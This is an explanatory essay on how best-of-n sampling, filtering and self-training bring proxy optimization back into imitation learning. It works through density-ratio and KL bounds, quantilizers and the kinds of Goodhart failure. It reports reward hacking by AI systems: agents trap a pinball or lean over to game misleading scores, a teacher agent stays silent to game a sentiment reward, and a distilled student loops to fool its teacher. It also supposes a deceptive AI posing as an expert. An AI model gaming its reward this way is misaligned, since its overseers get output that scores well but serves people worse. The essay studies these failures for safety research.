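# Selection on top of imitation: best-of-n sampling, filtered demonstrations and self-training

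## What imitation promises and where selection enters

Imitation learning trains a model on recorded demonstrations of a task, teaching it to predict each action from the situation that came before it. Engineers have used the method for helicopter flight, self-driving cars and game-playing programs. The first stage of training a language model is also imitation learning, with human writing as the recorded behavior and the next word or piece of a word as the action to predict. Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, adjusts a model to increase a numerical reward for its behavior. Imitation learning uses no such reward. It trains the model, called an imitator, to reproduce the distribution of behavior in its demonstrations.

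Some researchers think imitators are safer because they have no score to maximize. Optimized systems often go wrong because the score they optimize only roughly matches what people want. But developers seldom rely on imitation alone. They reintroduce a score when they generate several outputs and keep the best one, discard weak training examples, or retrain the model on its own better outputs.

### How an imitator learns

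The simplest and most common form of imitation learning is behavioral cloning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains it as maximum likelihood estimation, in which training adjusts the model's parameters to give high probability to the actions the expert took in each recorded situation. The usual penalty for each action is log(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave it. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01.

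Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, derived a guarantee for training with this penalty, which is also the basis of language-model training. Suppose the model class contains |Π| candidate models, one of which behaves exactly like the demonstrator, and training uses n recorded runs. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between the imitator's distribution over whole runs and the demonstrator's is at most 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n, so doubling the number of runs halves the bound. Hellinger distance measures the gap between two probability distributions and is zero only when they are identical. The result holds even if the demonstrator is bad at the task. It also covers demonstrators who act differently on different occasions, in which case the imitator approaches the whole spread of their behavior.

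If an imitator is trained on many answers that people wrote, and three in ten people answer a certain question in a single sentence, about three in ten of the imitator's answers to that question will be a single sentence too. A program draws each answer at random from the probabilities the model has learned, without comparing candidates to find the best one. The distribution of these unselected answers is the imitator's base distribution.

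Imitation also copies human faults, so misconceptions and arithmetic mistakes appear in the samples about as often as in the data. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models this as an expert who sometimes errs, and finds that cloning is then guaranteed only to be close to that erring expert.

### The argument that imitation avoids Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Two terms make it precise. The true value of an output is how good it is by the standard people care about, and the proxy score is a measurable stand-in for true value. OpenAI gives the helpfulness and factual accuracy of a response as examples of true value. Judging them takes careful human checking, so the company trains a reward model to predict human preferences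 and uses the model's predictions as the proxy. For the question-answering imitator, true value is how well an answer informs the person who asked. Suppose developers train a scorer on human ratings to produce the proxy score, and the scorer slightly favors long answers.

The argument for imitation starts from the premise that there is no proxy score. The demonstrations carry no rewards, and the training penalty measures only how well the model predicts them, not how good they are. Optimizing the penalty harder yields a more faithful copy, because its minimum lies at the demonstrator's own distribution. This answers the objection that the penalty is itself a measure and therefore open to Goodhart's law.

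That defense weakens when the learner can influence the conditions under which it is measured. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text, and at each step a teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next word. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) describes students that fall into repetitive loops, which make the teacher's predictions resemble the student's without any gain in reasoning. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions cut the measured gap between student and teacher 63-fold. Ordinary cloning doesn't have this problem, because its contexts come from recorded behavior that the model cannot alter.

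The next premise is that an imitator does not search for actions that maximize reward. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) point out that a capable reinforcement learner acts to maximize reward even if it understands perfectly well what people want. Training an imitator also involves strong optimization, but the goal is to make it indistinguishable from a human.

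Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, disputes this premise, arguing that human decisions come partly from planning, so a model that imitates them well has probably learned something like a planning process, and probably not exactly the right one. For example, a person might plan only a few steps ahead, while the model infers a version with no such limit. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like the unlimited pursuit of a goal, so a good imitator would learn people's limited planning. This reply is persuasive for a good imitator but applies less to a mediocre one. It also concerns human extinction, so it does not rule out many smaller failures.

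If both premises hold, errors in a score can't affect the imitator's answers. Suppose a scorer wrongly gives top marks to any answer that repeats its conclusion forty times. If one human answer in a million does this, roughly one in a million of the imitator's answers will too, because the scorer plays no part in producing them. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) proved a formal version of this for an imitator that can ask the demonstrator for help and does so less and less often. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability under the imitator also has an upper bound. *When can a mimic surprise you?* makes the related point that, under some conditions, a person who can forecast the training data can also forecast the imitator, even if that person tracks only coarse features, such as a book's genre,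 and could never write the book.

All of this assumes that the imitator can do what the human does. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, grants that a perfect copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do" but describes a case where the imitator can't be perfect. A human stacks blocks successfully 95 percent of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks but can knock them over just as a human does. By several natural measures of similarity, the best imitation is a robot that fails every time, because the human never succeeds that slowly. The essay suggests going back to maximizing something, such as a rater's score for how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behavior, but this gives up the first premise.

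### Four ways a proxy can fail

A selection step is any rule that keeps or favors some outputs or data because of their proxy score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses such a rule to set up its account of how proxies fail. Each possible state of a system has a true value G and a measured value M. Whoever is in charge cannot see G, so they choose a threshold c and allow only states where M is at least c.

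Regressional Goodhart arises because M equals G plus noise, so selecting for high M selects for high noise as well as high G. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, so the team will be better than a random one, but the players won't be as exceptional at basketball as they are in height.

In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the old relation between score and value no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so its readings track wind damage well only up to that speed. The relation can also break down with an accurate gauge if someone fits too simple a formula to ordinary cases and then applies it to extreme ones.

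The scorer that favors length can fail in both ways. Suppose the true value of answers varies with a standard deviation of one point, and the scorer adds independent noise with a standard deviation of half a point. If both follow a bell curve, answers that score two points above average are only 1.6 points better on average. The other 0.4 points are scoring error, some of it from rewarding padding. The highest-scoring answers are still the best ones to pick. Now suppose the scorer was trained on answers of fifty to five hundred words, where longer ones usually did contain more. It may then give a record score to five thousand words of repetition that no reader would finish.

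Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when agents with other aims exploit the measure, as in the story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that only regressional and extremal Goodhart can arise from selection alone, so these are the kinds to expect first when someone only filters an imitator's output. They are easy to confuse with causal Goodhart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses a scorer that has learned to treat length as a sign of quality, when the two are only correlated. Selection then produces longer answers that are no better. On Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, this kind of mistake about causes makes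 the regressional or extremal effect worse as long as people only select answers, and becomes causal Goodhart when someone starts padding them.

According to *Embedded Agency*, as optimization gets stronger, regressional effects tend to appear first, followed roughly in order by causal, extremal and adversarial ones. Weak optimization may show no sign of a later extremal failure. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional kind does not feel like something the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it is very broad. The objection has some force here, because in the bell-curve example regressional noise only makes selection less rewarding than it looks, whereas an extremal failure can leave the selected answers worse than unselected ones.

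### Where selection enters

Few language models in use today are pure imitators. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), all the leading ones are trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty that keeps them close to a purely predictive base model. The penalty is on KL divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. But selection by a score can also enter without reinforcement learning, at four places between the raw data and the finished answer.

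Selection first enters in the choice of training documents. A developer collects web pages, runs a classifier to estimate their quality, and trains on the pages that pass. If the classifier scores long pages slightly higher, they make up a larger share of the training data than of the web. The guarantee that Foster and colleagues proved still applies, but the imitator now approaches the distribution of the pages that passed. A more faithful imitator therefore reproduces the classifier's bias more faithfully, and nothing in the training penalty shows that a score was used.

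Selection can also act on demonstrations, the smaller sets of worked examples that teach a model a particular task. Raters score the human-written answers, and the developer drops the low-scoring ones or gives the high-scoring ones more weight in training. With both documents and demonstrations, selection can only change the proportions of what people wrote, so it cannot promote an answer that nobody gave.

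The simplest way to apply the scorer to the model's own samples at the time of use is best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions, choosing the best of four samples gave a significant boost in human preference, and the best of 64 beat the version trained by reinforcement learning. Even a slight bias in the scorer can matter a lot, because if four answers are about equally good, a small preference for length determines which one is kept. Selection leaves the model unchanged and alters only how often each of its possible answers reaches the reader. The ratio of the new frequency to the old is called the density ratio.

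Retraining on selected samples makes the change permanent. The developer has the imitator write many answers, keeps those that score well and trains the model on them. This shifts the base distribution, and the next batch is sampled from the shifted distribution. Suppose a fifth of the answers are padded, and the scorer passes 60 percent of padded answers and 40 percent of the others. If the model copies the surviving answers exactly, the padded share rises to 27 percent after one round, 46 percent after three and about 94 percent after ten, even though the scorer's bias stays the same.

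*When can a mimic surprise you?* describes a thought experiment in which developers tune a book-writing imitator on whether a random reader comes to agree with a book's thesis. Ordinary books, on all sorts of subjects, persuade the reader one time in a hundred. After tuning, the imitator persuades nearly everyone, and every book it writes argues that the sky is blue. A single round of selection that kept only the books that persuaded their reader would have preserved the mix of subjects found among persuasive books. Each further round would multiply the advantage of the safest theses until little else remained. So a score that does little harm when selection is light can ruin the output when selection is heavy.

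## How to measure the strength of a selection step

A selection step is strong if it moves the imitator's output far from the base distribution. The density ratio and the KL divergence both measure that distance. For best-of-n sampling, both depend almost entirely on n, so anyone can work them out without access to the model or the scorer.

### The best-of-n distribution

Suppose a program draws n independent answers to a question, and the scorer never gives two of them the same score. Write p(y) for the base probability of an answer y, and F(y) for the share of base samples that score lower than y. For y to win, one of the n draws must be y and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The draw that produces y can come in any of n positions, each with probability p(y), and the others all score lower with probability F(y)ⁿ⁻¹. The best-of-n distribution is therefore

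n · F(y)ⁿ⁻¹ · p(y),

the form in which Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, also give it. The factor in front of p(y) is the density ratio.

In best-of-n sampling with n = 4, an answer that outscores 90 percent of base samples appears 4 × 0.9³, or about 2.9, times as often as before. The median answer appears half as often, and an answer at the tenth percentile appears 1/250 as often. Only answers above the 63rd percentile become more common. With n = 64, that threshold rises to the 94th percentile, and the median answer practically disappears.

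The formula uses only the ranking of the answers, so changing the scores has no effect if their order stays the same. The formula also doesn't depend on the scorer's quality. A scorer that ranked answers by an arbitrary code computed from their letters would shift the distribution exactly as far as one that ranked them by accuracy. The density ratio and the KL divergence measure how much selection has taken place, whether the answers get better or worse.

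### The density ratio and the KL divergence

Since F(y) is at most 1, the density ratio of best-of-n sampling is at most n. This bound holds even when scores tie, because best-of-n sampling can only return y if y is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n · p(y), however the answers are scored. The bound can support a safety guarantee. For example, if one base answer in a million contains a certain mistake, the chance that best-of-4 sampling returns an answer with that mistake is at most four in a million.

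The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of the density ratio, taken over the selected outputs, and its unit is the nat. OpenAI uses it as the measure of how much optimization a method has done. For best-of-n sampling the log density ratio is ln n + (n − 1) · ln F(y), so the only unknown is the average of ln F for the winning answer. The F values of the n draws are n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the winner has the largest. The largest falls below t with probability tⁿ, which means that its nth power is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. The logarithm of such a number averages −1, so ln F averages −1/n. Putting this in gives

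KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model is close to ln n − 1 nats. Drawing ten times as many samples then adds only about 2.3 nats, which is why OpenAI considers best-of-n sampling suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

The KL divergence also limits how much selection can change the average quality of the output. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) states that if the true value of an output lies between 0 and R, selection cannot raise the average by more than R · √(KL/2). The underlying inequality works in both directions, so the average cannot fall by more than that either. The limit is informative only for light selection, because at 2 nats, which best-of-n sampling reaches at about n = 20, it equals the whole range from 0 to R.

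### Filters on the same scale

A filter that keeps the top share q of outputs removes the rest and makes each surviving output 1/q times as likely as before. This density ratio is the same for all survivors, so the KL divergence is ln(1/q). Keeping the top half gives a density ratio of 2 and a KL divergence of 0.7 nats, and keeping the top tenth gives 10 and 2.3 nats. The same measures can be used to compare a developer's discarding of nine demonstrations out of ten with a program's sampling of several answers to keep one.

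The table puts both on one scale. Its fourth column gives the chance that the selected answer outscores a fresh sample from the imitator, which is n/(n + 1) because each of the n + 1 samples is equally likely to score highest. The last column gives the filter with the same KL divergence.

| n | Highest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of outscoring a base sample | Equivalent filter keeps |
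|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.64 | 80% | top 53% |
| 16 | 16 | 1.8 | 94% | top 16% |
| 64 | 64 | 3.2 | 98.5% | top 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% | top 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% | top 0.0045% |

A filter that keeps the top tenth of answers and best-of-10 sampling have the same maximum density ratio, but the filter has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats and best-of-10 only 1.4. The filter's is higher because every answer that passes it has a density ratio of 10, while in best-of-10 sampling only the very best answers come close to that.

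*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) compares best-of-n with a threshold filter as ways of producing an answer. Its version of the filter, called rewind-and-repeat, draws answers until one reaches the threshold. With a threshold at the top tenth, this takes ten draws on average, the same number as best-of-10, and the result outscores a fresh base sample 95 percent of the time instead of 91. The threshold rule therefore scores higher for the same average computation, while best-of-n scores higher for the same KL divergence. The paper also gives a simple way to estimate the threshold rule's KL divergence when q, the fraction of base samples that reach the threshold, is unknown. If the first acceptable answer arrives on draw M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals ln(1/q) on average.

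### When scores tie

Beirami and colleagues proved that ln n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, though many papers treat it as exact. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n sampling returns the worse output with probability 1/2ⁿ, so it can at most double the frequency of the better one. The true KL divergence therefore never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula gives 3.2 at n = 64 and grows without limit.

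The formula fails here because the program keeps drawing the same output, which ties with itself. The error is small when repeats are unlikely. If no single output has a base probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 64 and outputs no likelier than one in a million, that bound is 0.008 nats. Most answers of a paragraph or more are far less likely than one in a million, but short factual answers can be much more likely. When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma, an open language model from Google, "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about n = 20.

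Different outputs can also tie if the scorer is coarse. The extreme case is a verifier that only passes or fails an answer. If a fifth of the imitator's answers pass and the program picks at random among the passing ones, no answer can become more than five times as likely, so the KL divergence stays below ln 5, or about 1.6 nats, however large n is. Aminian and colleagues report that Youssef Mroueh obtained similar upper bounds without assuming that every output has a different score.

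The KL divergence may level off as n grows and then rise again. Beirami and colleagues constructed a model with five possible outputs. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The KL divergence levels off at around ln 4, or 1.4 nats, once best-of-n sampling reliably picks the best of the four common outputs. It rises again when n gets close to 10,000 and the rare output begins to appear, eventually approaching 9.2 nats. In such a case, tests at moderate n would not reveal the later rise.

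### The unit of selection

The program can also select while an answer is being written, rather than among complete answers. It draws n versions of the next passage, keeps the highest-scoring one and continues from there. Each choice can multiply the probability of a passage by up to n, so after m choices the density ratio of the whole answer can be as high as n^m. Beirami and colleagues showed that the KL bounds for the individual choices add up, giving a total of at most m(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

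Suppose a 500-word answer consists of ten 50-word passages, and the program picks the best of four versions of each. It writes 2,000 words in total, the same as if it picked the best of four complete answers. But picking passage by passage raises the maximum density ratio from 4 to about a million, and the maximum KL divergence from 0.64 to 6.4 nats. To reach 6.4 nats with complete answers, the program would have to choose among roughly 1,600 of them.

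These are upper limits, and actual values are often much lower. A word that the imitator would have written 90 percent of the time can become at most 1.11 times as likely, so selection has little effect where the text is predictable. According to Beirami and colleagues, stepwise selection generally reaches similar combinations of score and KL divergence with an n ten times smaller than selection among whole answers needs, but it requires a scorer that can judge unfinished answers.

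The same multiplication applies to an imitator that takes a series of actions. If a program picks the best of four candidates for every email an assistant sends, each email has a density ratio of at most 4, but a particular sequence of twenty emails can become up to 4²⁰, or about a trillion, times more likely. The relevant figure depends on whether one bad email is enough to do the damage or it takes a combination of emails. Training repeatedly on selected outputs can compound selection in a similar way.

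When a filter acts on a pool of answers to different questions, the strength of selection can vary between questions. A filter that keeps the top tenth of the pool has an overall KL divergence of 2.3 nats, but it may keep most of the answers to an easy question and one in a thousand of the answers to a hard one. For the hard question, the density ratio is 1,000 and the KL divergence is 6.9 nats. A developer who reports only the overall acceptance rate can therefore understate how strongly the filter selects on some questions. Best-of-n sampling avoids this because it applies the same n to every question.

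### How much score each nat buys

Gui and colleagues found the distribution that outscores the base model most often at a given KL divergence. It multiplies the base model's probability of each answer y by a factor proportional to e^(c·F(y)), where the constant c sets the strength of the selection. Best-of-n sampling comes very close to this optimum. The gap is largest at n = 2, where the selected answer outscores a base sample 66.7 percent of the time, compared with about 67.6 percent for the optimum at the same KL divergence.

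This is because best-of-n sampling multiplies probabilities by F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, or e^((n−1)·ln F(y)). When F is close to 1, ln F nearly equals F − 1, so the factor behaves like the optimal one with c = n − 1. Large n concentrates the selected answers near F = 1, where the approximation is best.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) closed most of the remaining gap by making n random. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, draws one answer plus a Poisson-distributed number of further answers, and keeps the best. Averaging over the random number turns the power of F into an exponential. For the same average percentile, the method uses at most 0.007 nats more than the optimum, compared with about 0.02 for plain best-of-2, so the refinement gains little in practice.

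The results so far depend only on the ranks of the scores. If the size of the score matters, the optimal factor is an exponential of the score, and best-of-n sampling matches it somewhat less closely. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximate match under strong assumptions, with an exponential that steepens roughly as the square root of ln n. How much of the possible gain best-of-n sampling loses depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, best-of-4 sampling raises the average score by 1.03 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 for the optimal distribution at the same KL divergence. For n = 64 the figures are 2.34 and 2.52. The loss in both cases is still small, between 7 and 9 percent.

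Near-optimality here refers to the proxy score. If the scorer overrates padded answers, best-of-n sampling is also close to the most efficient way to obtain them. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, proved a different optimality result that allows for an imperfect scorer. They assume that the scorer usually ranks two typical base samples correctly. Best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n is then about as good as any method that works by drawing and scoring samples, if the aim is to win comparisons on true value. If n is too large, it can still select poor answers that score high.

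### Why equal KL is not equal optimization

OpenAI warns that "not all nats are equal", because reinforcement learning achieves less than best-of-n sampling at small KL divergences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* similarly reports that reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both for the initial improvement in true value and for the later decline. It concludes that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods, although it gives consistent trends within each method.

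The two methods differ partly because best-of-n sampling changes an answer's probability only according to its score, so the relative frequency of two answers with nearly equal scores barely changes. All of its KL divergence comes from favoring higher-scoring answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model step by step, and each step can also change wording or style in ways unrelated to the score, which adds KL divergence without raising the score.

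Conversely, a well-aimed change can matter a great deal even when its KL divergence is small. A model might behave like the imitator 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise print one particular harmful text, to which the imitator would give a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Its KL divergence from the imitator would be only about 1 nat. Best-of-6 sampling has almost the same KL divergence but can make that text at most six times likelier, so the text remains practically impossible.

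Gui and colleagues found a milder version of the problem with Pythia-2.8b, a small open language model. They trained the model to imitate best-of-8 sampling, using the best and worst of eight samples per prompt, and compared it with models trained by two standard methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers. At similar win rates, the standard methods changed the answers far more, in some cases nearly doubling their average length. The estimated KL divergence did not reflect these differences in length, which a reader would notice at once.

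Even two pure selection rules with the same KL divergence can differ in how large their density ratios get. A filter that keeps the top tenth and best-of-26 sampling both have a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats, but the highest density ratio is 10 for the filter and 26 for the sampling. The KL divergence is an average, so it doesn't show how the change is distributed. For their results, Sriraman and Block replace it with measures based on how often the density ratio exceeds a chosen level. In best-of-64 sampling, for instance, about half of the selected answers have a density ratio above 32. These measures lie between the average and the maximum, and they reflect a concentrated change like the one in the harmful-text example, which barely affects the KL divergence.

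## Whether the best of an imitator's samples is still human-like

Best-of-n sampling only returns answers the imitator wrote, and it makes no answer more than n times as likely as before. So if the imitator rarely does anything a person wouldn't do, the selected answers should stay fairly close to human behavior, at least while n is small.

Suppose one in a million of the imitator's answers contains instructions that would seriously injure anyone who followed them. Best-of-1,000 sampling can raise that rate to at most one in a thousand, and only if the scorer ranks the harmful answers above all others. In that worst case, a service that answers a million questions a day would go from about one harmful answer a day to about a thousand. The bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody anticipated, but it's reassuring only if the harm was already rare enough in the imitator's answers.

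### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer, a design with a similar bound. It ranks the actions in a base distribution by a score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top tenth. With q = 1 it is a pure imitator, and as q approaches zero it becomes an optimizer that can choose only among actions the demonstrators might take. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the proposal, gives the example of a system meant to reduce cancer rates. An optimizer might do this by making some other fatal illness more common. If that plan is very rare in the base distribution, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, however well it scores.

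Taylor's guarantee limits the average hidden cost, where hidden cost is the amount by which the proxy score overstates an action's true value. Suppose hidden costs are never negative and average k over the base distribution. The quantilizer chooses each action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does, so its average hidden cost is at most k/q.

Suppose a disaster has a hidden cost of 1, everything else has none, and one demonstration in a hundred is a disaster, so k = 0.01. With q = 0.1, the average hidden cost of the selected actions is at most 0.1, so up to one in ten could be a disaster. With q = 0.01, the limit is 1, and every selected action could be a disaster, which happens if the disasters are exactly the top-scoring hundredth of the demonstrations.

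Stronger selection improves the guarantee only while the average score rises faster than k/q. The table shows this trade-off when proxy scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. k is again 0.01, but a single action can now be arbitrarily bad. The last column shows the average true value that the quantilizer is guaranteed to reach.

| Share kept (q) | Average proxy score | Highest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed average true value |
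|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.10 | 1.65 |
| 0.025 | 2.34 | 0.40 | 1.94 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10.00 | −6.63 |

The guarantee is best when q is around 0.025. If hidden costs averaged 0.1 instead of 0.01, the best q would be almost 0.2. Developers seldom know k, since hidden costs are by definition what the score leaves out, so they can't easily tell which q is best.

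LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a practical design. But best-of-n sampling comes close to it, and by the same argument its average hidden cost is at most n · k. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* describes best-of-n sampling as simpler and almost as good. If scores follow a bell curve, best-of-10 sampling averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and a 0.1-quantilizer averages 1.75, while both keep the average hidden cost to at most 10k.

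Taylor also proved that no other method has a better guarantee when the only thing known about the hidden harm is its average under the base distribution. If a method makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution, all the hidden harm might come from that action. Even methods that maximize a weighted sum of the score and similarity to the demonstrations are vulnerable to this. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that when actions vary continuously, such a method can choose a single action with zero probability under the demonstrations, and the harm it does then has no limit.

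### When the guarantee fails

The k/q limit assumes that an action can be much worse than its score but not much better. Carey worked out that if actions can be up to c points better than their score, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q, because unmeasured benefits in most demonstrations can mask larger harms in the rest. With c = 0.05 and q = 0.1, this further drop is 0.45 points.

If instead no action is more than c points worse than its score, but benefits have no upper limit, pure optimization guarantees at least the highest available score minus c, and pure imitation guarantees at least the average score of the demonstrations minus k. Carey proved that no quantilizer in between can guarantee more than the better of the two. When neither harms nor benefits have a limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

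Selection loses its guarantee in that last case because it makes some actions rarer, and those may be the ones with large unmeasured benefits. The bound on the density ratio does not prevent this, as it only limits how much more common an action can become. Suppose half of all human answers about a certain medicine warn of a dangerous interaction with another drug. If the scorer ranks every answer with the warning below every answer without it, best-of-8 sampling leaves the warning in only one answer in 256. Each selected answer is one a person might have written, but patients are worse off. Taylor's assumption is therefore most plausible for narrow tasks in which the score captures nearly all the benefits.

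### Quantilizers in three simulated tasks

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading scores. Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to copy only the top-scoring fraction q of recorded human play, with q as low as 0.01. Carey compared them with an imitator trained on all the recordings and a reinforcement learning agent trained to maximize the score.

| Task | True goal | Proxy score | What the optimizer did | Quantilizers compared with the imitator |
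|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Drive a car to the finish quickly | How far to the right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Keep a one-legged robot up and moving forward | How far it leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, about the same at larger q |
| Video Pinball | Score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | Points in the game | Trapped the ball so that it kept bouncing | Somewhat worse |

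The quantilizers beat the optimizer on true performance in all three tasks. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines, but the plain imitator did somewhat better than the quantilizers in two of the tasks.

The results don't match the theory either, because quantilization worked best in Hopper. Only Video Pinball satisfies Taylor's assumption, since its unmeasured part can only be a penalty. In Hopper, people who leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so the top-scoring recordings really were better to copy.

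Lack of data may explain some of the poor results. The guarantee applies to a random choice from the exact top share of the base distribution, but the network learns from a limited sample and copies it imperfectly. Carey had 3,835 recordings for Hopper and only 380 for Video Pinball, so the top hundredth is about 38 recordings for Hopper and four for Video Pinball. In Video Pinball, the proxy score also showed no clear trend as q fell. Stronger selection therefore didn't reliably raise the score it selected for, which makes Video Pinball a poor test of whether quantilization avoids Goodhart's law. Best-of-n sampling doesn't have the data problem because it leaves the imitator unchanged.

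### The imitator is not the human

Taylor's guarantee depends on the average hidden harm under the base distribution. When a program selects among an imitator's samples, the base distribution is the imitator's, not that of the people it copies. The two distributions can look very similar and still differ in rare, harmful actions. The training penalty applies to what people actually did, so it is large if the imitator rules out something people do, but very small if the imitator gives some probability to things they never do.

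Suppose no person would ever take a certain action, but the imitator takes it one time in a thousand. This adds only about 0.001 nats to the average training penalty. If a scorer ranks the action above everything else, best-of-1,000 sampling selects it 63 percent of the time. That rate is within the bound of n times the imitator's probability, but it exceeds any multiple of the human probability, which is zero.

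Cohen and colleagues argue that an imitator can be expected to give such actions noticeable probability in new situations, especially if the behavior is simple. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives shorter ones more weight. One hypothesis might describe a person's behavior correctly. Another might predict the same behavior until some event happens for the first time, and then predict that the person will pursue the highest possible score. Until the event happens, the data fit both equally well, so if the second takes 20 more bits to write down, it keeps about a millionth of the first's weight however much data the imitator has seen. An optimizer can wait for the event and then act as the second hypothesis predicts. More training data helps very little, because simple events that have never happened before keep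 occurring.

This theorem concerns an idealized imitator that no computer could run, so Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the base model for the teacher. The agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats over the whole conversation.

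With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment scorer gave each empty reply a neutral half point. Most of the KL divergence came at the beginning, because after a few empty turns Mixtral itself predicted more of them. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher was silent less consistently, but a language model comparing the conversations still judged the base model the better teacher 85 percent of the time.

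A KL divergence of about 10 nats is enough to turn a behavior with a probability of one in 22,000 into a certainty. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent found behavior that is more common in the imitator than in the people it imitates. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because silence was simple for some reason other than being optimal for the reward.

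The agent learned by reinforcement learning. Ordinary best-of-n sampling would hardly reach the same distances, since 20 nats takes more than a billion samples. Selecting passage by passage could reach them with far fewer samples, since 16 successive best-of-4 choices can produce up to 10 nats.

As a possible remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, that asks the demonstrator for help when it is unsure. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns it. With high probability, this never exceeds the demonstrator's own probability, so the n-fold bound would also hold relative to the human. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator, and it sometimes has to stop and wait for a person.

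An imitator of internet text can also imitate more than ordinary people. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, considers a language model prompted to describe how a good person would carry out a task. As the number of samples grows, the best one may come from an imagined biologist more capable than any living one, or from a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer becomes more powerful than its base model only by becoming more dangerous. A reply to the post objects that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems with no base distribution, for tasks where light filtering is enough. It argues that training distributions that are already unsafe pose a greater danger. Both points are compatible with the k/q limit, which rises when q shrinks or k grows.

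### Ordinary answers in an unusual pattern

A system that selects among an imitator's samples may behave as no person would, even if a person might plausibly write each selected answer. Suppose one in twenty human reference letters is glowing, the imitator matches that rate, and the scorer prefers glowing letters. Best-of-64 sampling then produces a glowing letter 96 percent of the time. Each letter would pass as human, but no honest referee praises nearly everyone, and an employer can no longer use the letters to tell candidates apart.

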